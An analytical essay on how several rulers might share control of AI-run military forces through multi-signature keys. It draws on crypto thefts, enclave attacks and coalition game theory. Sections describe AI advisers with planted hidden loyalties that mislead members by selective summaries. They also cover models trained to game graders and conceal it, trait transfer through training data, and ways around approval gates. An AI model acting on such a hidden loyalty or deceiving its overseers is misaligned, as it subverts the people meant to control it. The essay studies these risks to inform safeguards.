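Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, had a five-person Security Council with emergency control over its software, which any two members could use. On 1 April 2026, an attacker used the council's powers to take about $285 million. The attacker had misled two members into signing harmful changes in advance, according to BlockSec (2026). Approvals on that network normally expire quickly, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

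Drift said that the attacker had not exploited any flaw in its software and that it had no evidence of stolen keys (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The gate received two valid signatures and did what its rules allowed. Press reports varied slightly on the size of the loss. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) noted early speculation that the attacker had relied on deceiving people.

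The council had changed its membership only days before. Blockaid, a security company advertising its own product as a remedy, reported that four of the five members were new and that changes took effect as soon as two people had signed. New members may not yet know what a normal request looks like, so a handover is a good time to mislead them.

An expiry date on each signature would have made the saved approvals useless unless the attacker acted quickly. A delay of a day or two would have given the other three members time to object. But a council is likely to exempt emergency powers from the delay, since they exist for cases that can't wait, and a faction will then look for a way to use them. One compromise is to let emergency powers stop actions immediately but never start them. At Neutron, halting the network saved most of the money. The operators of a connected network then moved about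 1.73 million tokens out of the attacker's wallet, which shows that they could have taken anyone else's tokens too.

### A hundred keys and one flaw

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft so far (The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026)). According to the analytics company TRM Labs, they had broken into the system that authorises transactions and could use it to empty the wallets.

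Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that the hackers had got in through an engineer's laptop. The company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. It later reported other points of entry. The update did not give the number of approvals the system required, but that number matters less if a thief can instruct the system that collects the signatures.

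About half the money was in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers can freeze remotely, and the issuers froze them. TRM Labs estimated that another $2.4 billion was out of reach. If a council commanded all of a country's forces, there might be nobody outside it who could freeze stolen drones in the same way. Twenty minutes is also too short for members who learn about orders from a daily log.

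Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, used threshold signatures. Its 150 validators each held one share of the key, and a signature needed 100 shares. The validators also replaced the key every three days, according to White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. On 21 November 2026, an attacker signed with the key anyway and took about $12.6 million, nearly everything the service held.

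The attacker had paid the minimum deposit to register as a candidate validator. The account never became an active validator, but the existing ones accepted connections from it. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) indicates that the attacker then used a flaw in another supplier's networking software to run programs on the validators' machines and copy their shares. Chainflip has not yet confirmed every step.

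If each validator had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that 100 out of 150 were corrupt would be about one in 10⁶². That estimate doesn't apply when the same flaw exposes all of them. Replacing the key every three days didn't stop the attack, because it took less than 20 hours from registration to theft.

An automatic monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. Chainflip had not yet connected the monitor to its staff alerts because it had raised false alarms before, and nobody raised the alarm for another 52 minutes. The staff then changed the keys, but a timeline in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* shows that the thief took another 10.5 bitcoin with the old key three hours after the new ones became active. Changing a key protects only the gates that have stopped accepting the old one, so drones out of radio contact would still accept the old key.

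The signing method itself can also have a flaw. In 2023 the security company Fireblocks found weaknesses in some of the most popular protocols for shared signing, some of which could let a single dishonest participant obtain the whole key. Blockworks reported that the weaknesses affected 16 providers and software libraries, so five companies that each used a different supplier might still have had the same problem.

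Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of security block on each AI chip, with different cryptography, so that no single flaw unlocks the whole chip. Some blocks would use no cryptography and just compare long secret numbers. Council members could likewise use different software to protect their keys. A thief would then need a separate flaw for each of three members. But more versions mean more code to check, and a rival who wanted only to block the council's orders could target the weakest three.

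### Flaws in the keys themselves

Secret sharing protects a key only if nobody could guess the key or copy it before it was divided. In 2021, a software update to Coldcard, a small device for storing bitcoin keys offline, stopped it from using strong randomness to generate keys. This made some keys possible to guess, and owners lost about $116 million (Fortune (2026)). If a dealer created a council's key on such a device, a thief might be able to guess it without seeing any shares, even if the dealer had divided it correctly.

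Thieves can also tamper with a device before its owner receives it. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* reports that more than 300 people who had bought Ledger storage devices lost between $86 million and $93 million. Ledger said the affected devices appeared to come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and an antenna, which captured the secret words needed to recreate the owner's keys and sent them to the thief over a mobile network.

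Joint key generation protects well against weak randomness, as long as at least one member's device is truly random. In the earlier example, the five members chose 2, 9, 4, 1 and 8, and the key was their total, modulo 17. If the first four numbers were easy to guess but the fifth was truly random, an attacker would know that the first four added up to 16, but the total could still be anything. One good device does not protect against hidden transmitters, however, because three devices that leak their shares reveal the whole key. To guard against this, the members would need to buy from separate suppliers and have experts open some of the devices, and even then one member might have influence over several suppliers.

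A higher threshold, the obvious response to a theft, would have made little difference in most of these cases.

| Theft | Approvals required | Would requiring more have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Yes, if the extra ones came from other organisations |
| Multichain, 2023 | Shares from several servers | No, because one person's account contained all the servers |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 | Probably not, because the signers all used one website |
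| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Yes, because the attacker would have had to mislead more people |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | Probably not, because the validators used the same software |

### Whoever holds the building

A council that ran its shared model in a secure enclave would rely on the chip's attestation. In the autumn of 2025, two papers showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a $50 device between the processor and its memory to break Intel and AMD enclaves. *TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, obtained secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, for less than $1,000. With those keys, the researchers could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

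Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. Nvidia said that physical security at the site reduces the risk.

These replies mean that rulers who share a data centre can't use the enclave in place of guards. A member whose troops held the building could forge an attestation, get the others to release their shares of the key and then copy the weights. The council could make secret tampering much harder by requiring guards from every member and putting the machines in sealed rooms, but this wouldn't stop a faction that took the building by force. If drones guarded the building, a faction that had already got round the drones' gate could order them to stand aside.

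### A model with a hidden loyalty

None of these attacks is necessary if the model already favours one member. Suppose three members sign an order to protect the capital during a protest. The model checks the signatures correctly and sends the drones, but it puts most of them outside the offices of the favoured member's rivals, with a plausible military reason for each position. An AI with the same loyalty might also leave a flaw in the gate's software if it writes the next version.

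The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in small models was much simpler than this. Davidson and colleagues worry most about company leaders who have already replaced their staff with obedient AI, because those leaders could plant a loyalty without anyone else knowing. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, showed one way traits can spread from one model to another. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points. An auditor who searched such training data for suspicious passages would find nothing, though a preference for owls is very different from a plan to seize power.

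Auditors do better when they can examine more than a model's outputs. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who saw only outputs, mostly failed too. A member who trained the council's model might refuse to show the others the training data, but that refusal would be a reason for them not to use the model.

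Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Additional audits help more when they differ from one another. If each of five auditors has a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty and they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they share the same tools and blind spots, that chance stays near 70%. The developer may also have far better AI than the auditors, which Davidson and colleagues expect would make detection very difficult.

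Separating duties makes it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. If one team chooses the training data, another runs the training and a third approves the finished model, a plotter would need help from several of them. But if AI systems do the work of all three teams and one executive commands those systems, that executive could plant the loyalty without anyone else's help.

A weight fingerprint is a short number calculated from all of a model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and no one knows a practical way to make a different model with the same one. Auditors can publish the fingerprint of the model they examined, and the gate can block any other model from loading. This stops a member from swapping in a different model after the audit. But if the auditors missed a loyalty, the gate will still load the disloyal model. The fingerprint also doesn't cover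 the written instructions and outside information that people give the model after loading it, which can greatly change its behaviour.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. They expect government oversight and technically enforced terms of use to be more durable, because no one person can remove them. They also advise governments to buy military AI from several providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one provider's model would not affect every drone. A faction with a model loyal to it in a fifth of the forces might still win if the other forces did nothing, as happened in the coups in Dahomey and Ghana.

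### AI that finds the flaws

A faction no longer needs many expert hackers to search an approval gate for weaknesses, because AI models can help find them. In October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, and there were no reports of mass attacks.

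Millions of people depended on PHP, and experts had been reading its code for decades. The code for a council's gate would be much newer, and far fewer people would have examined it. But it could also be much shorter and so easier to check completely, perhaps with a mathematical proof that the gate never accepts an order without enough signatures. The proof would not cover the radio software, the maintenance tools or the members' own devices. Chainflip lost its key shares through a networking library, not an error in the mathematics of threshold signatures.

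Defenders can use the same models, as the PHP researchers did, so the outcome depends partly on who has the best one first. If one member has exclusive access to a stronger model, as Davidson and colleagues fear, that member can find a flaw the others' models miss and has a strong incentive to hide it. Members could agree to give one another equal access and to let all their models examine the gate, but they would still need time to repair any flaws. Software repairs might take days, but if the flaw were in the chips' wiring, the council would have to replace the chips. Until the repair was finished, any member who knew about the flaw might be tempted to use it before another member did.

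### Five members and one adviser

Council members can also lose their independence without anyone stealing a key or planting a secret loyalty, because they would probably all ask an AI what an order meant and whether to sign it. If each member independently had a 10% chance of approving a harmful order, a 3-of-5 rule would cut the chance of the council approving it to 0.9%. If all five followed the advice of one AI that wrongly endorsed such orders 10% of the time, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single ruler with that adviser.

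If the adviser is secretly loyal to one faction, its errors will favour that faction. It could give accurate advice for years and mislead the members only on the one order that mattered. It could do this without lying, by burying the dangerous clause in a summary or by recommending that the members sign while the most suspicious of them was travelling.

Each member could use a model from a different company. That would protect against a loyalty planted in one of the models, but less well against honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

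Human advisers would add some independence if they had their own sources of information and did not rely on the same models. But they would be slow, so members could consult them only on the few orders that could change who is in charge, and might still need an AI to identify those orders.

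## Whether the keyholders would stay partners

Even if nobody can bypass the approval requirement, the keyholders can still use it against one another. If any three of the five council members can change the list of keyholders, they can expel the other two and never consult them again. All five would presumably have promised not to do this, so their partnership would depend heavily on whether they could believe one another's promises.

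### A promise with nobody to enforce it

A general planning a coup might need the chief of police to keep officers off the streets that night, and might offer a quarter of the new government's revenue for life in return. Once the general has appointed loyal police commanders, the chief has nothing left to withhold, and breaking the promise would save the general a quarter of the revenue. The chief can foresee this and may refuse to help, even if the general means to pay. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It also hurts the general, who loses an ally worth paying for. Courts solve the problem for ordinary contracts, but no court has power over a dictator.

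Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* argues that a credible threat of violence has to back any power sharing between a dictator and his allies. The dictator can use his position to gain power at the allies' expense, for example by putting friends in charge of the army, and the allies try to deter this by threatening a coup. They can still make that threat in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has grown too strong for it to work.

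Carles Boix and Milan Svolik added in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013) that parties, legislatures and councils help such deals last. Regular meetings let the allies check what the leader is doing, so they are less likely to revolt over a misunderstanding. But these institutions fail once the allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel. Allies could lose the ability to make that threat under any ruler with an army of obedient drones.

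### Why a leader might want a council that can remove them

The allies' threat also has to be strong enough. Myerson (2008) worked out how strong in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. In his model, a ruler collects a steady income and occasionally has to fight a challenger. The ruler needs captains for these battles, and they fight only if they expect a large enough share of the income afterwards.

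In one example, a ruler earns 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and future income is discounted at 5% a year. Rival leaders each end up with 30 captains, who are paid 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total. Being in power is worth 100 in today's money to a ruler who pays the captains. A ruler who pays nobody keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives, then loses for lack of captains, which makes being in power worth 90 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2), or 360.

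If the captains can only refuse to fight next time, the leader therefore does better by cheating them. They can foresee this, so they never join. If they can depose a cheat immediately, cheating is worth nothing to the leader and paying them is worth 100. An ambitious leader does better by giving supporters a court, where they meet regularly and can depose the leader. The supporters also need to know how the leader treats each of them, because otherwise the leader could cheat them one at a time. The others can take even one courtier's unexplained absence as a warning.

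If no challengers ever came, keeping everything would be worth 90 ÷ 0.05, or 1,800, and refusing to fight would be an empty threat. Myerson regards rulers who terrorised their own courtiers, such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, as exceptions, because they spread so much suspicion that nobody could organise against them. Normally, a leader whom people expected to behave like this could not recruit supporters, and every regime eventually needs captains who fight willingly. Robot soldiers would remove the need for willing captains and reduce the need to recruit supporters.

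Myerson also considered supporters who insist on equal shares. Each new member then costs the others more, so they prefer a smaller group. In the same example, rival groups of equals would have 18 members each instead of 30. If challengers came less than once every 20 years, the members would want their group to be smaller than their rivals', however small the rival groups were. A ruling council of five with no serious enemies would have a similar reason to question whether it needed all its members.

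### What a key can replace

A key can restore some of the power that allies lose when they can no longer revolt. If the drones stop unless three members sign new orders, three members who feel cheated can refuse to sign. They don't need to find loyal troops or wait for a challenger, and the effect is immediate, as with Myerson's strongest court.

Refusing to sign is also a more believable threat than a coup. Allies who threaten a coup over a modest theft may be bluffing, since the attempt could get them killed, but they could easily hold up a few mandates for a week. The council could therefore settle small disputes before they grew.

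But under a 3-of-5 rule, a chair with two reliable friends can ignore the other two members. Refusing to sign only stops the drones, so if the chair also has a private guard, grounding everyone else's forces might help the chair.

Keyholders can also lose their influence much faster than army officers can. A dictator who wants to escape the army's influence has to win over or replace many officers, which takes time and may alert allies. A flaw in the gate could remove all the keyholders' influence within hours.

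In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. By that standard, council members who hold only keys are in a weak position. They would be safer if each also controlled something the others needed, such as a data centre or the teams that maintain the drones, but that would also put each of them in a better position to stage a coup.

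Members also have to act together. If the chair detains one member, each of the others may hope that somebody else will object first, because the only one who refuses to sign may be the next to disappear. Members who refuse are safe once there are three of them. Secret sharing might help by letting members submit sealed refusals that open only when there are three, so nobody would have to go first.

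### Why five might become four

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version published in 2008) studies which ruling groups would hold together if no one could enforce promises. A group is self-enforcing if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable afterwards. The results for a council assume that each member has one vote, that more than half the votes are enough to expel people, and that those expelled lose all their power. They also assume that each member wants a larger share of power but above all wants to remain in the group.

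A group of two is stable because neither member has more than half the votes. A group of three is unstable because two members can expel the third and then be safe from each other.

In a group of four, three members must agree to expel the fourth. But a group of three is unstable, because two of them would expel the third. A member who expects to be expelled next will not help, so the group of four survives. In a group of five, three members could expel the other two, but the same fear would stop them. Four members can safely expel the fifth, so the group shrinks to four. Groups of six and seven also shrink to four. A group of eight is stable, because expelling anyone would take at least five members, and groups of five, six and seven are all unstable.

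The abstract of the paper appears to contradict this. It describes two-person groups as generically not self-enforcing and predicts that three-person juntas should be more common. The word "generically" explains the difference, because it excludes exact ties. If one of two partners has even slightly more power, that partner has a majority alone and can expel the other. Three are then safe, because the weaker member of any pair would know what came next. Small inequalities that break every tie change the whole pattern:

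| Size of group | Exactly equal votes | Slightly unequal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Stable |
| 2 | Stable | Shrinks to 1 |
| 3 | Shrinks to 2 | Stable |
| 4 | Stable | Shrinks to 3 |
| 5 | Shrinks to 4 | Shrinks to 3 |
| 6 | Shrinks to 4 | Shrinks to 3 |
| 7 | Shrinks to 4 | Stable |
| 8 | Stable | Shrinks to 7 |

The next stable size is 16 with equal votes and 15 with slightly unequal ones. A council of five is unstable in both cases. Keys can make votes exactly equal, which would favour a council of four. Giving the chair a casting vote would break ties and favour a council of three or seven.

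Stability is also easy to lose. If one member of a stable council of four dies, two of the remaining three can expel the third. The council would have to fill the seat before that happened, but the survivors might prefer to leave it empty because each one's share of power would rise from a quarter to a third.

Acemoglu and colleagues also give conditions under which the group excludes its most powerful members. Suppose four rulers have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, so that a majority is more than 11. The three weaker rulers have 12 between them and can expel the strongest. Any two of them could then expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because the stronger could expel them next. None of the three would side with the strongest ruler at the start, because that ruler would have a majority in any smaller group and could expel everyone else. For the same reason, a council might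 first expel a member who owned most of the data centres.

These predictions rely heavily on the keyholders' foresight. With equal votes, a council of four is safe because the member who would be expelled second refuses to help expel the first. But if three plotters each thought they had a one-in-three chance of being that member, each would see a two-thirds chance of ending up with half the power, which averages to a third. That is more than the quarter each has now, so someone willing to take the risk might join.

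Power can also shift unexpectedly. In 43 BC, Octavian, Antony and Lepidus divided command of the Roman world. Lepidus lost his share in 36 BC when his soldiers deserted to Octavian, who defeated Antony five years later. A key can prevent this, because a council member's vote changes sides only if the member does, and a rival can't take control of the drones as long as the gate works.

### Expelling someone by signature

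In the model, expelling somebody takes fewer votes once the group has shrunk. A gate might instead always require three signatures to change the keyholders. Three of five members could then expel the other two, and after that nobody could expel any of the three without that person's signature. The three would have no reason to fear a second purge, and the minority would lose the protection that this fear gives it in the model.

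| Signatures always needed to change keyholders | Smallest group that can expel the rest and then be safe | Share of power for each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of the original 5 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 of the original 5 | 4 | 25% |
| All 5 | Nobody can expel anyone | 20% |

If the gate automatically lowered the number of required approvals from three to two after two members had gone, any two of the remaining three could expel the third. That risk would give the three more reason not to expel their colleagues, so lowering the number could be safer than keeping it at three. The protection works only if the three can't change the rule when they expel the other two.

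Unanimity is the obvious defence, and *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) gives an argument for it. The paper models a king's council in which any member can fight for the throne. The winner can propose to persecute other members and seize their property, and the council votes on the proposal. Peace is guaranteed only if any single member can block it. Under any other rule, all the members fight for the throne in every round if they care enough about the future.

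The council's members fight because staying out does not protect them. A member who keeps quiet can still lose everything, while one who wins can seize another member's property. Newcomers take the losers' seats, so the council never shrinks to a size at which its members are safe. Patience makes the fighting worse, though it usually helps people cooperate, because a stolen estate pays its new owner for years. Control of an AI-run economy would be worth much more than an estate.

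It also matters who can propose new rules. In the model, if only the king can, every rule short of unanimity turns into dictatorship. The council may even approve this unanimously, because all its members expect to fight for the throne anyway and want the winner to have as much power as possible. If an ordinary member proposes the rules instead, the council adopts unanimity and keeps it. A council that shared an AI system should therefore not let its chair alone decide which changes to the keyholders it votes on.

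Li and colleagues cite the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party as relying on unanimity because its members fear persecution. In October 2022, seven months after the date on their paper, Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. Consensus among the leaders was a custom that no gate enforced, so the example is better evidence of how weak a custom can be than of how a rule built into a machine would fare.

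A machine could require every keyholder to agree to any change in the keyholders or their keys, but then one member could block a change the council needed. If a member's key were stolen, the council couldn't replace it until everyone agreed, and a colleague could demand a larger share of the revenue before signing. The council also couldn't remove a member with dementia who refused to leave.

Death is even harder to provide for. If the rule required the consent of living members only, a death would not block changes to the list, but four members could remove the fifth by murder. Each member could instead name an heir in advance, whose key the gate would accept after the member's death. Killing a member would then achieve little unless the heir was part of the plot.

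The worst weakness is that if ordinary orders still need only three signatures, three members can order the drones to arrest the other two. The prisoners would remain keyholders, since nobody can remove them from the list without their consent, but the other three would need them only to change that list. Requiring all five signatures for every order would prevent this, but it would also stop the forces whenever one member was ill or refused to sign. A ban on using the drones against council members might help, if the gate could detect such an order. Signature rules also don't restrain human guards who take one member's side.

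A separate court could approve expulsions instead. In Li and colleagues' model, this keeps the peace without unanimity only if enough of the judges can never join the council and persecuting a member also harms the judges enough. Otherwise, the king can buy their approval. A council could give the judges separate keys for expulsions and program the gate never to accept them as members. It would be harder to ensure that they refuse bribes from people who control an entire economy.

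### When breaking the agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie give a test for whether two rival states would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. It compares the value of cooperating, which they set at 1, with what a state could expect if it cheated first. Cooperation holds if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U(W) | How much a state values winning the AI race, compared with cooperating | 1.5 |
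| P(doom) | The chance that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides | 0.1 |
| P(W\|D) | The chance that the first state to defect, or break the agreement, goes on to win if there is no catastrophe | To be found |

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. With the example values, 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, so cooperation holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. A state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning for cheating to be the better choice.

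If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops to 0.56, and an advantage slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Raising the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 33% would bring the limit back to about 0.75. The answer depends on two numbers that nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have, for which winning would be worth little more than 1, and states that value resources in proportion to their amount, for which it would be worth between 2 and 10. They based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%, and assumed that the risk would be higher in an unrestrained race.

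Even a state that is certain to win would do worse on average by cheating than by cooperating if P(doom) is more than 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this limit as 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2, where both give 50%. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct limit is 33%, not 67%, and when it is 10, the correct limit is 90%, not 10%. In that last case, a reader relying on the printed formula would think cooperation safe at a 20% risk of catastrophe, though a defector with an even chance of winning could expect 10 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4, instead of the 1 from cooperating.

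The same test applies to joining an agreement in the first place. A state with an 80% chance of winning the race could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, by staying out, so its rival would have to offer it terms at least 8% better than equal ones. A company head who already had the best model might also refuse to join a council as one of five equals.

Fear can also undo an agreement that both sides would like to keep, because each side might attack first if it expects the other to do so. In the first example, suppose each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is about to cheat and win outright. Cooperation is then worth 0.7, and the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.52.

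### Five people instead of two states

A council of five gives its members more ways to cheat than two states have, because they can form groups. Suppose each member values power in proportion to their share of it. A single ruler who took everything would have five times a fifth share, so U(W) would be 5. For three plotters, who would each have a third, it would be 1.67. If the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, the test gives these results:

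| Number of plotters | Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of success above which the plot pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 89% |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, one or two plotters have to bypass the approval requirement, which may keep their chances of success low. Three plotters already have all the signatures they need, so the rule makes them more likely to succeed. If their chance of success is 95%, each can expect 1.67 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 1.4 times what they have now.

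A 4-of-5 rule for both orders and changes to who holds the keys would deter plots better. Four plotters with the same 95% chance of success could each expect only 1.07 times their present share, and a little extra danger or loyalty might be enough to stop them. But the keyholders would deadlock more often.

Fear of catastrophe would probably restrain the members less than it restrains states. Two states that abandon an agreement may start an arms race or a war, but three council members with valid signatures might arrest the other two in an hour without damaging anything. If there were no risk of catastrophe, the three would expect to gain from the plot whenever its chance of success was above 60%.

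Retaliation would also be weaker, since an expelled member might have no forces left. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the first defector's chances close to even, but the council's members would need warning before the order took effect, because detecting a plot even minutes after the arrests would be too late.

Losing, on the other hand, could be worse for a person than for a state. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer conquest by its rival to destruction by AI, so scoring both as 0 makes cheating look less tempting than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in their first example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. For a council member, losing could mean execution, so a score of 0 fits better. A member who expected a comfortable exile would risk less by plotting.

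Council members also might not value power in proportion to their share. Somebody with a fifth of a vast AI-run economy could already buy almost anything, so five times as much might bring them little extra pleasure. But sharing is harder for people who want status, or who want the whole country to follow their religion or ideology. Ambitious people are more likely than most to end up on such a council, so counting on them to be easily satisfied would be risky.

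Small risks also add up over the years. Five members can form ten different trios, four of which exclude any given member. If each trio had an independent 2% chance per year of turning on the others, a member's risk of expulsion would be about 8% in the first year and 55% over ten years. If it took four members to expel the fifth, only one group could threaten each member, and the same 2% yearly chance would give a ten-year risk of 18%. Real plots would not be independent, since three friends who have worked together for years may be much less dangerous than three strangers. The risk could rise suddenly if one of those friends died and a stranger inherited the key.

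## Whether a few could share power permanently over everyone else

Five people who share the keys to an AI system could keep those keys secure and stay loyal to one another, and everyone else could still have no way to remove them from power. People who study AI disagree about whether shared keys would make this outcome more or less likely.

### Several rulers instead of one

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies would be less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy alone. Each country would fear that the others might disempower it, so each would probably demand checks and balances. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group probably doesn't, even if one of them does. Davidson and colleagues reason similarly that each AI company should share its AI's capabilities with several independent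 groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. A dictator also never has to answer an opposing argument. Several rulers with different moral views would have to negotiate, and each could concede what mattered least to them.

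Checks that keyholders demand for their own safety may protect other people too. If keyholders who fear one another ban drones from operating inside the country, protesters are safer as well. A narrower ban on using drones against council members would protect only the five members.

Much depends on what the members are like. Suppose a council votes on whether to abolish elections, and each member decides independently.

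| Chance that each member would refuse | Chance that a single ruler abolishes elections | Chance under a 3-of-5 rule | Chance under a 5-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | 94% | 33% |

A majority rule makes the council more likely to do what its typical member wants. That is reassuring if the members are elected leaders with voters at home, but alarming if they are five people who took power by force, since anyone with strong objections would probably have stayed out of the plot. Requiring all five signatures lowers the risk in every row, but the council might then also need all five to give power back.

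### What outsiders gain when rulers quarrel

The opposing view is that other people should fear a stable partnership among rulers. People without power have often gained rights because the powerful quarrelled. A faction that needs allies can offer votes or rights in return for support. In 1867, Britain's Conservative government roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outdo the Liberals, whose own reform bill had failed the year before.

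Shared keys could end such bargains. A faction with a secure veto doesn't need a crowd to protect it, and the crowd has little to offer once machines do the fighting and the work. Shared keys would also protect the rulers from the coups and civil wars that brought down many earlier regimes. If this is right, everyone else will be worse off the better the keyholders solve their own commitment problem.

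A small group sharing power might not need force to keep it. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. Rulers who controlled those choices could create a population that sincerely supported them.

But even with the lock, keyholders could disagree about how to treat the public, and whether that helped anyone would depend on the rules. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two members sympathetic to the public could warn people, but they couldn't stop the other three from using every drone. If the rules let any two members ground the drones, a parliament might have time to act.

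Outsiders are safest if many keyholders must agree to use force, but only a few are needed to stop it or to give power away. Keyholders who feared one another might accept the limits on force, but they would be very unlikely to let a few colleagues give away the whole group's power.

### An oversight committee in fiction

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, imagines a group in this position. In one of its two endings, the US government merges the leading AI companies into a single project. An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AI. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

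These rules are meant to protect the members from one another, but they also affect the 2028 election. Few members support the opposition candidate, and the logs prevent them from secretly giving the AI's advice to their own candidate. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise alert the public. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election.

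The story leaves open what the committee does next. Voters would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. Members who favoured democracy might then warn Congress. If the committee split, the AI would not work for just one side, so Congress could gain real influence. A larger group would be more likely to include enough people who cared about outsiders, and power might spread further.

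Alternatively, some members might purge the rest and keep power permanently. They might fear that under a more open government, superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. The AI might also offer them a plan with little risk and no violence. In the scenario, the members would probably settle this among themselves in 2028, and the public might still not know the result two years later.

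Because the scenario is fiction, it can't show which outcome is more likely. It does suggest that a council could keep shared logs as a safeguard, since they make it easier for a single member to expose the others. The scenario is explicitly a forecast, not a recommendation. In July 2026, its writers recommended a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries developing AI gradually over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

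### How an agreement might outlast its makers

History gives some reason to expect any bargain among rulers to break down. Keyholders die, and their successors want different things. Rivals build AI systems that the keyholders don't control. Someone also has to interpret old rules in new circumstances, and can change the bargain by doing so.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could overcome these problems. They thought it would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued them for at least millions of years. They defined a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome becomes much less uncertain. Laws and leaders could still change after that, but only within a narrow range.

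In MacAskill's account, the rulers first agree on a constitution, which can be as complicated as they like. They train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and make every military and police robot obey the constitution too. They store copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, the stored original checks that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

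Keeping several copies makes accidental changes very unlikely. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of damage between inspections, the chance of damage to three or more would be about one in 100,000.

A council that did this might not need its keys any more, because the AGI would enforce the agreement without further signatures. Two countries could use the same method for a treaty if each could check that the other's military AI would obey it. MacAskill thinks such checks would require advances in understanding what a model's weights do.

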